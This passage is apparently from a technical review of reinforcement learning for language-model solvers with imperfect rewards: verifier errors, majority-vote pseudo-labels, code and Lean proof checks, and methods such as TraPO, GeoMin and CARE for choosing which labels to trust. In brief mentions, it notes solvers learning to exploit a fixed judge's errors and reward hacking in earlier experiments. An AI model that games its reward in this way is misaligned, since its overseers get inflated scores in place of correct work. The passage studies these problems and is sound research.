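Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a condition for when accepted errors become more common. They assume a fixed verifier that accepts every right solution and some wrong ones. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the directions in which the model's parameters would have to move to make right solutions, accepted errors and rejected solutions more probable. If q is the share of accepted solutions that are wrong, it grows exactly when

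(s_H − s_G)·(s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term measures whether learning to write correct solutions instead of rejected ones also favours accepted errors over correct solutions. It is negative when the skills that produce correct solutions also help the solver avoid accepted errors. The second term is never negative. It increases with q because accepted errors receive more of the reward when they are already common.

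Suppose the first term is −0.3 and ‖s_H − s_G‖² is 1. If 20% of accepted solutions are wrong, the sum is −0.1 and training reduces that share. If 40% are wrong, the sum is +0.1 and training increases it. The same verifier can therefore improve one solver and harm another. Both terms also change as the solver learns, so training can help at first and harm later.

Reward can keep rising while the share of solutions that are both accepted and right falls. If a verifier accepts 50% of solutions and 20% of those are wrong, then 40% of all solutions are accepted and right. If acceptance rises to 60% but 40% of accepted solutions are wrong, that share falls to 36%.

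Majority voting violates both of Moya and colleagues' assumptions. When the wrong answer 5 wins the vote on the cookie problem, the reward rule rejects every right solution. The rule also changes with the solver, so a small increase in a wrong answer's share makes that answer more likely to win the next vote. A fixed judge such as Gemma 4 26B doesn't have this feedback because its errors stay the same, although the solver can still learn to exploit them.

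Fixing the votes in advance would also remove the feedback, but Wilson and colleagues found that labels from the original model, though nearly as accurate as fresh votes, produced updates with much less of the component that true answers would have given. The solver had changed, so the old labels were less able to correct its current mistakes.

Wang and colleagues tried making updates more cautious when the vote is close. Their method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 cases, but these include two in which every method collapsed. In the cookie problem, the updates would be cautious at first, when only 45% of samples agree on 5, but the method would treat the label as reliable by the time 90% agreed. A close vote means that another sample might change the result, but a wrong answer can also win by a wide margin.

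Moya and colleagues prove that the questions, solutions and verdicts recorded during training would look the same whether the accepted solutions were right or wrong, so watching the training run more carefully can't reveal the errors. Detecting them takes information from outside the loop, such as an audit of some accepted solutions, known answers, or a program that checks part of the work.

### Weighting votes by running code

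Liao and colleagues add such a program to TTRL. In their method, T³RL, a small language model turns each solution into a short Python program, and a computer runs it. If the result matches the solution's final answer, the solution's vote counts five times as much. Training then proceeds as in TTRL, with the answer that wins the weighted vote as the label.

In the cookie problem, suppose this check passes half of the solutions that answer 6 and a quarter of those that answer 5. Out of 100 samples, the 35 that answer 6 have an average weight of 3 and receive 105 votes. The 45 that answer 5 have an average weight of 2 and receive 90, so the right answer, 6, wins. But a program copied from a solution may contain the same mistake. If the code multiplied 8 by 10, it would confirm the answer 5. If half of the solutions that answer 5 also passed, 5 would win by 135 votes to 105.

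The checks were unreliable. Their verdicts were correct about 73% to 75% of the time, but at most about 39% of the solutions that passed were correct. A pass was still useful because correct solutions passed more often than incorrect ones. Giving a smaller vote to solutions that failed the check was more dependable than ignoring them.

The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. In the "self-check" column, the solver wrote the checking programs itself. In the last column, a separate 1.5-billion-parameter coding model wrote them.

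| Solver | Before training | TTRL | T³RL, self-check | T³RL, separate checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 6.0 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 36.4 | 39.8 | 40.0 |

T³RL scored higher than TTRL in all 15 combinations of solver and benchmark, although many of the differences are smaller than the variation between runs. On MATH-500, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 74.6% with T³RL and 73.0% with TTRL. That consistency across combinations is better evidence of an improvement than any single gain. The separate checker solved only 1.7% of the AIME problems itself, so it can't have improved the solvers by supplying answers.

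Running the code contributed about half of the largest gain. When the separate checker judged solutions without running the code, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 18.3, halfway between TTRL and the full method. Letting the solver run code while writing its solutions, without checking them afterwards, gave worse results than ordinary TTRL. Liao and colleagues think this mixed programming mistakes with reasoning mistakes, and that the vote then rewarded both.

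The extra checks can save more text than they add. With 16 solutions per question, T³RL scored 20.0 on AIME and used 60% less text, including the checker's, than TTRL did with 64 solutions.

The advantage was much larger on a task that suits exact checking. In knights-and-knaves puzzles, each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which is which. The checker translated the solutions into logical constraints, which a program called Z3 then tested. Accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.6% with TTRL and rose to 78.5% with T³RL. This check compares the solution with the rules of the puzzle, whereas the Python programs mostly test a solution's own calculations.

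### Proving the voted answer

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) requires a formal proof before rewarding the majority answer. The solver writes eight solutions, and the most common answer is selected as usual. Other models then translate the question and that answer into the proof checker Lean and try to prove the answer correct. If Lean accepts a proof, every solution with that answer gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0. Only one answer per question needs a proof, which keeps the amount of computation manageable.

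A failed proof doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because the translation or the search for a proof may have failed. JURY-RL then withholds the reward from the majority answer and compares the remaining solutions with one another. Let α be the majority's share of the solutions. For a solution outside the majority, let z be the share of the other non-majority solutions that agree with it, and let z̄ be the average of z over that group. The rewards are

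- α(z − z̄) + cα² for solutions outside the majority
- −cα + cα² for solutions with the majority answer

where c = 0.01. The rewards for each question add up to zero.

Suppose that of 20 solutions to the cookie problem, nine answer 5, seven answer 6 and four each give a different answer. The majority answer is 5, with a share of α = 0.45, but Lean can't prove it. Each solution that answers 6 agrees with six of the ten other non-majority solutions, so its z is 0.6. The average z over all eleven non-majority solutions is 0.38. The solutions that answer 6 each get a reward of about 0.10, the four with different answers get −0.17 and those that answer 5 get −0.002.

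The fallback therefore promotes the runner-up, which is the correct answer in this example. If the majority answer were right and the proof failed for some other reason, the fallback would reward the most popular wrong answer.

Chen and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 problems from MATH. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks in mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

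| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.95 | 28.01 | 29.48 |
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Majority vote | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |
| Proof, or majority vote if the proof fails | 28.26 | 30.55 | 34.16 |
| Proof, or no reward if the proof fails | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| JURY-RL | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |

JURY-RL did about as well as training on true answers and beat majority voting by 0.9 to 2.8 points. Its validation accuracy rose steadily during training, while the methods that rewarded confidence collapsed.

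The third and fourth rows of the table describe the same reward, since rewarding the majority answer whether or not the proof succeeds is just ordinary majority voting. Yet their scores differ by 4.4 points for one model and 7.3 for another. Chen and colleagues attribute the lower scores to rewarding unproved answers, but that can't be the reason if ordinary majority voting rewards them too. Variation between runs or an unreported difference in the set-up is more likely, and either could also account for much of JURY-RL's lead.

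The direct measurements of label quality are easier to interpret. On the training questions, 84.5% of the answers that passed the Lean check were right, and the check accepted 88.0% of the right answers. A language-model judge accepted 96.1% of the right answers, but only 75.9% of all the answers it accepted were right. Lean itself seldom makes mistakes, so most of the check's false acceptances probably come from faulty translation, where Lean proves a statement that differs from the original question. For example, if a translator treated a dozen as ten in the cookie problem, Lean could correctly prove that the answer is 5.

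## Using a small labelled set to decide which pseudo-labels to trust

Programs and proof checkers can test an answer chosen by voting in mathematics. Most other subjects have no comparable test, but they often have a small number of questions with known answers. Training a solver directly on a few hundred of these answers improves it little, but they can help identify which pseudo-labels on the other questions are likely to be right.

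### Filtering 100,000 solutions with 200 known answers

Kato and colleagues tested this on Orca-Math, a set of mathematics problems, using the very small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They had the model, the solver, write solutions to 200 questions with known answers, and trained a copy of it, the verifier, to label each solution "true" or "false". The solver also wrote solutions to 100,000 questions without answers, and the verifier accepted 34,731 of these solutions. Kato and colleagues kept the 2,911 accepted solutions with the lowest entropy and trained the solver on these and the original 200 questions.

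They repeated the experiment with questions about photographs, such as whether a picture shows both ties and glasses. Here Llama3-8B writes a short program to locate and count objects, and a separate vision system runs it to get the answer. The table gives the solver's accuracy after each kind of training.

| Training data | Mathematics: solutions added | Mathematics: accuracy | Images: programs added | Images: accuracy |
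|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25.2 | 0 | 52.2 |
| 200 labelled questions | 0 | 26.6 | 0 | 51.8 |
| The 200, plus everything the solver wrote | 100,000 | 25.6 | 91,130 | 52.0 |
| The 200, plus what the verifier accepted | 34,731 | 27.4 | 42,152 | 53.6 |
| The 200, plus accepted with low entropy | 2,911 | 30.1 | 3,551 | 54.1 |
| 3,000 labelled (mathematics) or 2,000 (images) | 0 | 30.6 | 0 | 54.5 |

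In mathematics, the entropy filter contributed more than the verifier's verdicts. The solver was right about a quarter of the time, so roughly 25,000 of its 100,000 solutions would be correct if the unlabelled questions were as hard as the test questions. In that case, at least 27% of the solutions the verifier accepted were wrong, even if it accepted all the correct ones. Discarding nine tenths of the accepted solutions was worthwhile because so many remained. But with a pool of only 9,113 image questions, the entropy filter left 338 programs and lowered accuracy from 53.4% to 52.2%.

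Kato and colleagues removed solutions in order of entropy, starting with the highest. Precision, the share of accepted solutions that are right, hardly changed until they had removed about 90% of the solutions, then rose sharply. Filtering by the probability of the verdict gave little or no improvement, which is puzzling. If the verifier put all its probability on "true" and "false", both rules would rank the solutions in the same order, because entropy falls as the probability of the verdict rises (from 0.33 at a probability of 0.90 to 0.06 at 0.99). The rankings can differ only if some probability goes to other words. With 0.90 on "true" and the other 0.10 spread evenly over 100 other words, the entropy is 0.79 instead of 0.33. The entropy filter may therefore partly measure how much probability the verifier puts on the expected format, and it is unclear why that should indicate a correct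 solution.

Besides the 200 training labels, Kato and colleagues used 500 answered mathematics questions and 891 answered image questions for validation, to decide when to stop training and to choose the 10% cut-off. They say the method matches training on 10 to 15 times as much labelled data. If the validation questions are counted on both sides, the ratio falls to five times in mathematics (700 labels against 3,500) and 2.6 times for images (1,091 against 2,891). The mathematics test had only 500 questions, so the gain over training on 200 labels is about 17 more correct answers.

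Kato and colleagues retrained the solver but not the verifier. Their experiment shows that a verifier trained on 200 questions can make unlabelled questions useful for training a weak solver, but not that unlabelled questions can improve the verifier.

### Comparing how the solver learns each question

*TRAPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the known answers without training a separate verifier. It trains a solver by reinforcement learning on labelled and unlabelled questions together. The majority vote supplies the reward on an unlabelled question, but only if the solver seems to be learning that question in the same way as the labelled ones.

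1. In each pass through the data, the solver writes eight solutions to every question.
2. TraPO records the pass rate, which is the share of solutions that match the known answer, or the current majority answer if there is no known one.
3. During the first eight passes, only the labelled questions change the solver.
4. TraPO then compares each unlabelled question's series of pass rates with the average series for the labelled questions.
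5. The solver trains on unlabelled questions that are among the most similar 10%, or whose similarity is at least 0.4. Their series join the average.

The delay in step 3 is important because majority voting can create agreement on a wrong answer by rewarding it. While the unlabelled questions don't affect the solver, any growth in agreement on them must come from what the solver learned elsewhere. But the agreed answer can still be wrong. Suppose 45% of solutions to the cookie problem answer 5, 35% answer 6 and the other 20% contain scattered slips. If training on labelled questions removes the slips but not the mistake of treating a dozen as ten, the share answering 5 rises to 56%. A right answer's share would rise in much the same way, so TraPO might select the question.

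The similarity measure is the cosine similarity

cos(u, r) = Σ u_t r_t ÷ (√Σ u_t² × √Σ r_t²),

where u_t and r_t are the pass rate of the unlabelled question and the labelled average in pass t. This measure is surprisingly lenient for pass rates, which are never negative. If the labelled average rises from 0.2 to 0.6 in steps of 0.1 and a question's pass rate falls from 0.6 to 0.2 in the same steps, their similarity is still 0.78, well above the threshold. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, however, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced average accuracy from 42.6% to 39.4%. The code may therefore include a step that the formula omits, such as subtracting each series' mean.

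The paper also gives a bound on the solver's error on unlabelled questions:

R_u ≤ R_l + α(1 − s) + L(1 − C + √(ln(2n/δ) ÷ 2G)) + λ.

Here R_l is the error on labelled questions, s is the average similarity, C is the average share of solutions that agree with the majority, n is the number of unlabelled questions, G is the number of solutions per question and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The term λ accounts for differences between the two sets of questions, and α and L are constants. With n = 3,000, G = 8 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.85. If C is 0.6, the expression in brackets is 1.25, which is too large to limit a probability because probabilities never exceed 1.

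More solutions per question would shrink the square root, but the proof would still use the majority answer's share of the solutions as an estimate of the probability of the true answer. In the cookie problem, the majority share is 45%, while the probability of the true answer is 35%. If the solver collapsed and always answered 5, the majority share would be 100% and the bound would imply that the pseudo-label is almost certainly right. The bound therefore assumes that the majority answer is right, which the labelled questions were supposed to help establish.

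The experimental results are more informative. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks and three general ones.

| Labelled questions | Unlabelled questions | Method | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45,000 | Majority vote | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 | 0 | Known answers only | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 | 3,000 | Known answers and all majority votes | 39.2 | 50.2 |
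| 1,000 | 3,000 | TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 | 0 | Known answers only | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | TraPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 | 0 | Known answers only | 45.5 | 57.3 |

Adding all the majority-vote pseudo-labels without selecting among them didn't help. With TraPO's selection, adding 3,000 unlabelled questions raised mathematics accuracy by 3.2 points, compared with 3.7 points from adding 3,000 labelled questions.

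TraPO matched the performance of training on 45,000 labels while using fewer than a tenth as many. But training on 4,000 labels alone came within 2.4 points of training on 45,000, so the unlabelled questions explain less of the result than the first comparison suggests. Yang and colleagues also suggest that many passes over a small set can work better than a few passes over a large one, so some of the advantage may come from the training schedule. They used a validation set to choose the best saved version of each solver, which requires more known answers.

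The gains were smaller for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 1,000 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled questions. The model scored 20.7% in mathematics with TraPO, compared with 17.1% before training and 19.3% when training used majority votes without selecting among them. Yang and colleagues recommend the method mainly where training on the labelled questions already works well.

### Telling right solutions from wrong ones by their features

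Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026), many of whom also worked on TraPO, found in *GeoMin* that TraPO discards too many reliable questions. They tested it with Qwen3-8B-Base and compared its choices with the hidden answers. The pseudo-labels it selected were right 81.8% of the time, but it found only 12.3% of the reliable questions. They attribute the misses to the way TraPO compares each question's pass rate with an average. The average rises smoothly, while a single question's pass rate can fluctuate even if its majority answer is right.

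GeoMin instead compares solutions by their hidden states, the long lists of numbers in each layer of the language model when it finishes a solution. It scales each hidden state to length 1, so that only its direction matters. It then uses solutions to labelled questions to estimate an average direction μ for right solutions and another for wrong ones, as well as a concentration κ that measures how tightly each group clusters. It models the probability density of a direction z in each group as proportional to exp(κμ·z).

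Each solution k to an unlabelled question then gets a number d_k, which is positive if its direction fits the right group better and negative if it fits the wrong group better. The question's score is the average of σ_k d_k, where σ_k is +1 for solutions with the majority answer and −1 for the others. The score is high when the majority solutions fit the right group better and the others fit the wrong group better.

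Suppose that of 20 solutions to the cookie problem, nine answer 5, seven answer 6 and four give other answers. If the solutions answering 6 look right (d = 1) and the rest look wrong (d = −1), the score is (−9 − 7 + 4) ÷ 20 = −0.6, and GeoMin would probably reject the majority answer. But the solutions answering 5 may be neat and consistent apart from treating a dozen as ten. If they also look right, the score is (9 − 7 + 4) ÷ 20 = 0.3. To choose a cut-off, GeoMin fits two overlapping bell curves to the scores and keeps the questions that more probably belong to the curve with the higher mean.

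Before training, the directions of right and wrong solutions overlap too much for this to work. GeoMin therefore first trains on labelled questions alone. If some wrong solutions to a question look more right than some right ones, GeoMin triples the size of that question's updates.

With 10% of the questions labelled, GeoMin averaged 47.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.8% for TraPO, 43.2% for training on the labels plus all the majority votes without selection, and 46.7% for training with every question labelled. GeoMin's selected pseudo-labels were right 89.5% of the time and included 88.5% of the reliable questions. That precision is more impressive if the majority answer was less often right before filtering. If it was right 80% of the time, the filter roughly doubled the odds of a right label, and if it was right 50% of the time, the filter multiplied them by more than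 eight.

An ablation suggests that the unlabelled questions account for less of GeoMin's success than these figures imply. Removing the second stage, the only one that uses unlabelled questions, lowered accuracy by 1.7 points, to 46.2%. Training on 10% of the answers, with extra weight on confusing questions, came within half a point of training on all of them and beat every rival method in the comparison. When Zhu and colleagues kept the second stage but replaced the fitted distributions with cosine similarity to the average directions, accuracy was 45.6%, slightly lower than without unlabelled questions, so a moderately worse filter can apparently remove the benefit of using them.

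### Whether a share of labels prevents collapse

Labels can also stabilise training without selecting anything. Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, train very small solvers on unlabelled questions with rewards from larger models. One reward comes from Qwen3-8B, which reads a solution and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it is right. The reward is

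σ((log p(Yes) − log p(No)) ÷ τ),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and τ controls how sharply the reward separates good solutions from bad. Rewards below a cut-off become zero. With τ = 1 and probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the reward is 0.6. A second reward comes from a 6.7-billion-parameter verifier already trained on GSM8K solutions.

They tested two solvers on SVAMP, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, using unlabelled questions modelled on GSM8K. Three of the four runs that used only one of the two rewards and no known answers collapsed. None of the six runs that gave half the weight to known SVAMP answers collapsed, and their final accuracy was between 41.8% and 47.0%. Training on the known answers alone gave 40.1% for one solver and 41.4% for the other.

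The known answers may help because a habit that scores well with the judge but produces wrong answers loses reward on the labelled questions. But giving the known answers half the weight also halves the weight of the judge's reward, which could delay a collapse by itself. On GSM8K, adding known answers didn't raise the best accuracy, which was 40.7% with only the two model-made rewards and 40.1% with all three. Known answers alone gave 30.5%.

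Labels gave much less protection in *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The experiments used majority votes as pseudo-labels and replaced a randomly chosen 20% of them with known answers. Most runs with randomly or conventionally chosen labels still collapsed, and randomly chosen labels gave about the same accuracy as no labels. One likely reason for the difference is that the judge used by Shen and colleagues stays fixed, while majority votes change with the solver. Fixed verifiers can also fail, as the reward hacking in the uPRM experiments showed.

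### Which questions should get the labels

Random labelling wastes much of the budget. If the majority answer is already right, a known answer gives exactly the same rewards. Wang and colleagues therefore measure how much a label would change the update. Reinforcement learning converts each reward into an advantage by subtracting the average reward for the question and dividing by the standard deviation. If A is the list of advantages from the known answer and Ã the list from the majority answer, the corrective advantage gap is

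CAG = ‖A − Ã‖,

the length of the difference between the lists.

For the 20 solutions to the cookie problem, treating the majority answer, 5, as correct gives solutions that answer 5 an advantage of 1.11 and the others −0.90. Using the known answer, 6, gives solutions that answer 6 an advantage of 1.36 and the others −0.73. The gap between these two sets of advantages (CAG) is 8.2, close to the maximum of 8.9. In an idealised case where all G solutions influence the model equally and independently, the cosine of the angle between the two updates is 1 − CAG² ÷ (2G). Here the cosine is −0.66, so training on the majority answer pushes the solver largely in the wrong direction.

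If none of the 20 solutions had answered 6, they would all have received the same reward under the known answer, and an advantage of zero. The gap would then be only 4.5. Labelling such a question removes a harmful update but can't reinforce a right solution, because there is none. CAG therefore favours questions where a wrong answer gets the most votes but the solver sometimes finds the right one.

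Calculating CAG requires the known answer, so Wang and colleagues predict CAG before obtaining the label. Their method is called CARE, but is unrelated to the method of the same name for combining judges. A small classifier uses hidden states, solution lengths and how the answers are split to estimate whether the majority answer is right. CARE trains on the most reliable majority votes, with smaller updates for less certain ones. A second classifier predicts CAG for the remaining questions. CARE obtains labels for those with the highest predicted CAG and discards the rest. The new labels also help train the classifiers.

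The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when 20% of the questions in each batch have labels. For the oracle row, the researchers used the hidden answers to find the questions with the largest gaps.

| Training method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes, no labels | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| 20% labelled at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% labelled where answers were most divided | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
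| 20% labelled by true CAG (oracle) | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All labelled | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE did better than the oracle even though it had to guess the gaps. The oracle still trained on all the remaining majority votes, while CARE discarded many of them. The random, divided-answer and oracle methods all improved when Wang and colleagues trained only on the labelled 20%, so including the unlabelled questions had made their results worse. Deciding which pseudo-labels to leave out may therefore matter at least as much as deciding which questions to label.

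The 20% budget limits the labels per batch, and training goes through the questions twice, so up to 40% of the questions could receive a label.

A weakness of CARE is that it uses labels only for questions that the first classifier classifies as unreliable. If the classifier confidently classifies a wrong majority answer as reliable, nobody checks that answer, and the classifier gets little evidence of that kind of mistake.

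Spreading some labels across all levels of confidence would help. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that ranks questions by the solver's uncertainty, then obtains answers to a small sample from the whole ranking to measure how uncertainty relates to accuracy. It discards questions the solver has probably mastered, uses pseudo-labels for those of middling uncertainty and sends the most uncertain ones to experts. One configuration beat training on all the labels while using 57.9% of the training data and 29.3% of the annotations. However, sending the most uncertain questions to experts doesn't always fit with CAG, because some will have no correct solutions to reinforce.

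Choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If 1,000 points lie in order along a line, with all the "wrong" ones to the left of all the "right" ones, labelling the middle point and repeatedly halving the remaining range finds the boundary with about ten labels. *When Can Unlabeled Data Pools Replace Membership Queries?* (Sharma, 2026) gives a theoretical result that explains when similar savings are possible for classifiers that divide a space of n features with a flat boundary. The learner must choose examples from an existing pool, whereas an ideal learner could invent any example and ask for its label.

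Sharma considers boundaries that pass through the origin, so that only the direction of a point matters. Choosing from a pool then needs on the order of

n log³n × log(n ÷ (εδ))

labels to reach error ε with failure probability δ, provided that two conditions hold. No boundary of this kind may itself contain a positive share of the data, and every range of directions, or its mirror image, must contain some. If either condition fails, there are cases that need a number of labels proportional to 1/ε, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Reducing the error from 1% to 0.1% then takes about ten times as many labels, instead of slightly more. No pool size fixed in advance is enough for every distribution that satisfies the conditions.

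GeoMin's comparison is close to this setting because it also depends only on direction. If the right and wrong groups are equally concentrated, the comparison amounts to a flat boundary through the origin. But Sharma's main results assume that some boundary separates the groups perfectly, whereas right and wrong solutions overlap. Language models also have thousands of features per layer, so the number of labels given by the formula is far larger than the budgets in these experiments. The theory's more practical lesson is that choosing carefully which solutions to label can't save many labels if very few solutions in the unlabelled pool lie near the boundary.

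### From easy labelled questions to hard unlabelled ones

People can usually label easy questions more cheaply than hard ones. In 2024, Sun, Yu and colleagues proposed in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* that a verifier trained on easy, human-labelled tasks could help a solver improve on harder ones. Kato and colleagues cite this idea as part of the inspiration for their method, but their experiments don't test it, because they split the mathematics questions at random and the labelled questions were about as hard as the unlabelled ones. TraPO's main experiments also used random samples from a single dataset.

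If the labelled questions are easier than the unlabelled ones, a confidence threshold chosen on them can let through a much larger share of wrong solutions on hard questions, where the solver is usually wrong. Pass rates on easy questions tend to rise early in training, so TraPO might instead favour unlabelled questions that the solver also learns early and leave out the hard ones.

Verifiers retain some ability on harder problems. For example, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues trained one verifier on human step labels for MATH problems and two on automatic labels. The first beat the other two on olympiad problems, although it did much worse there than on grade-school problems.

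A verifier may be less accurate on unfamiliar questions as well as difficult ones. Shen and colleagues gave several judges a right and a wrong solution to each of 200 questions and counted how often the right one scored higher. For the verifier trained on GSM8K, it did so on 87.5% of GSM8K questions but only 80.5% of SVAMP questions. For Qwen3-8B, a general model, the figures were 88.0% on GSM8K and 93.0% on SVAMP. SVAMP was easier for the general model to judge, so the trained verifier's drop probably comes from SVAMP being different from its training data.

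Their results for solvers also suggest that learning transfers better from harder questions to easier ones than the reverse. Training on GSM8K helped on SVAMP, but training on SVAMP gave poor results on GSM8K. They also tested a solver on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and has harder versions with one or two extra clauses.

| Solver's training | Changed numbers | One extra clause | Two extra clauses |
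|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating worked GSM8K solutions | 22.9 | 7.4 | 3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on known GSM8K answers | 31.0 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| The same, plus unlabelled questions with model-made rewards | 37.5 | 15.7 | 2.2 |

Reinforcement learning on the known answers improved accuracy on problems with new numbers, barely improved it on problems with one extra clause, and lowered it on problems with two. Using the unlabelled questions nearly doubled accuracy on problems with one extra clause, but on the hardest version, accuracy remained below that of the solver trained only to imitate worked solutions. The unlabelled questions resembled GSM8K too, so they may have included few problems as long as the hardest ones in the test.

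Yang and colleagues tested transfer between subjects by combining 1,000 labelled mathematics questions with 1,000 unlabelled questions from other fields. TraPO averaged 56.9% on the three general benchmarks, compared with 57.8% when all 2,000 questions had answers and 45.8% to 51.9% for methods that used every pseudo-label. Much of the improvement may come from better general reasoning rather than from the subject of the unlabelled questions, because TraPO had reached 56.1% on the same benchmarks with 3,000 unlabelled mathematics questions. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that mathematics labels can guide the choice of pseudo-labels in other subjects.
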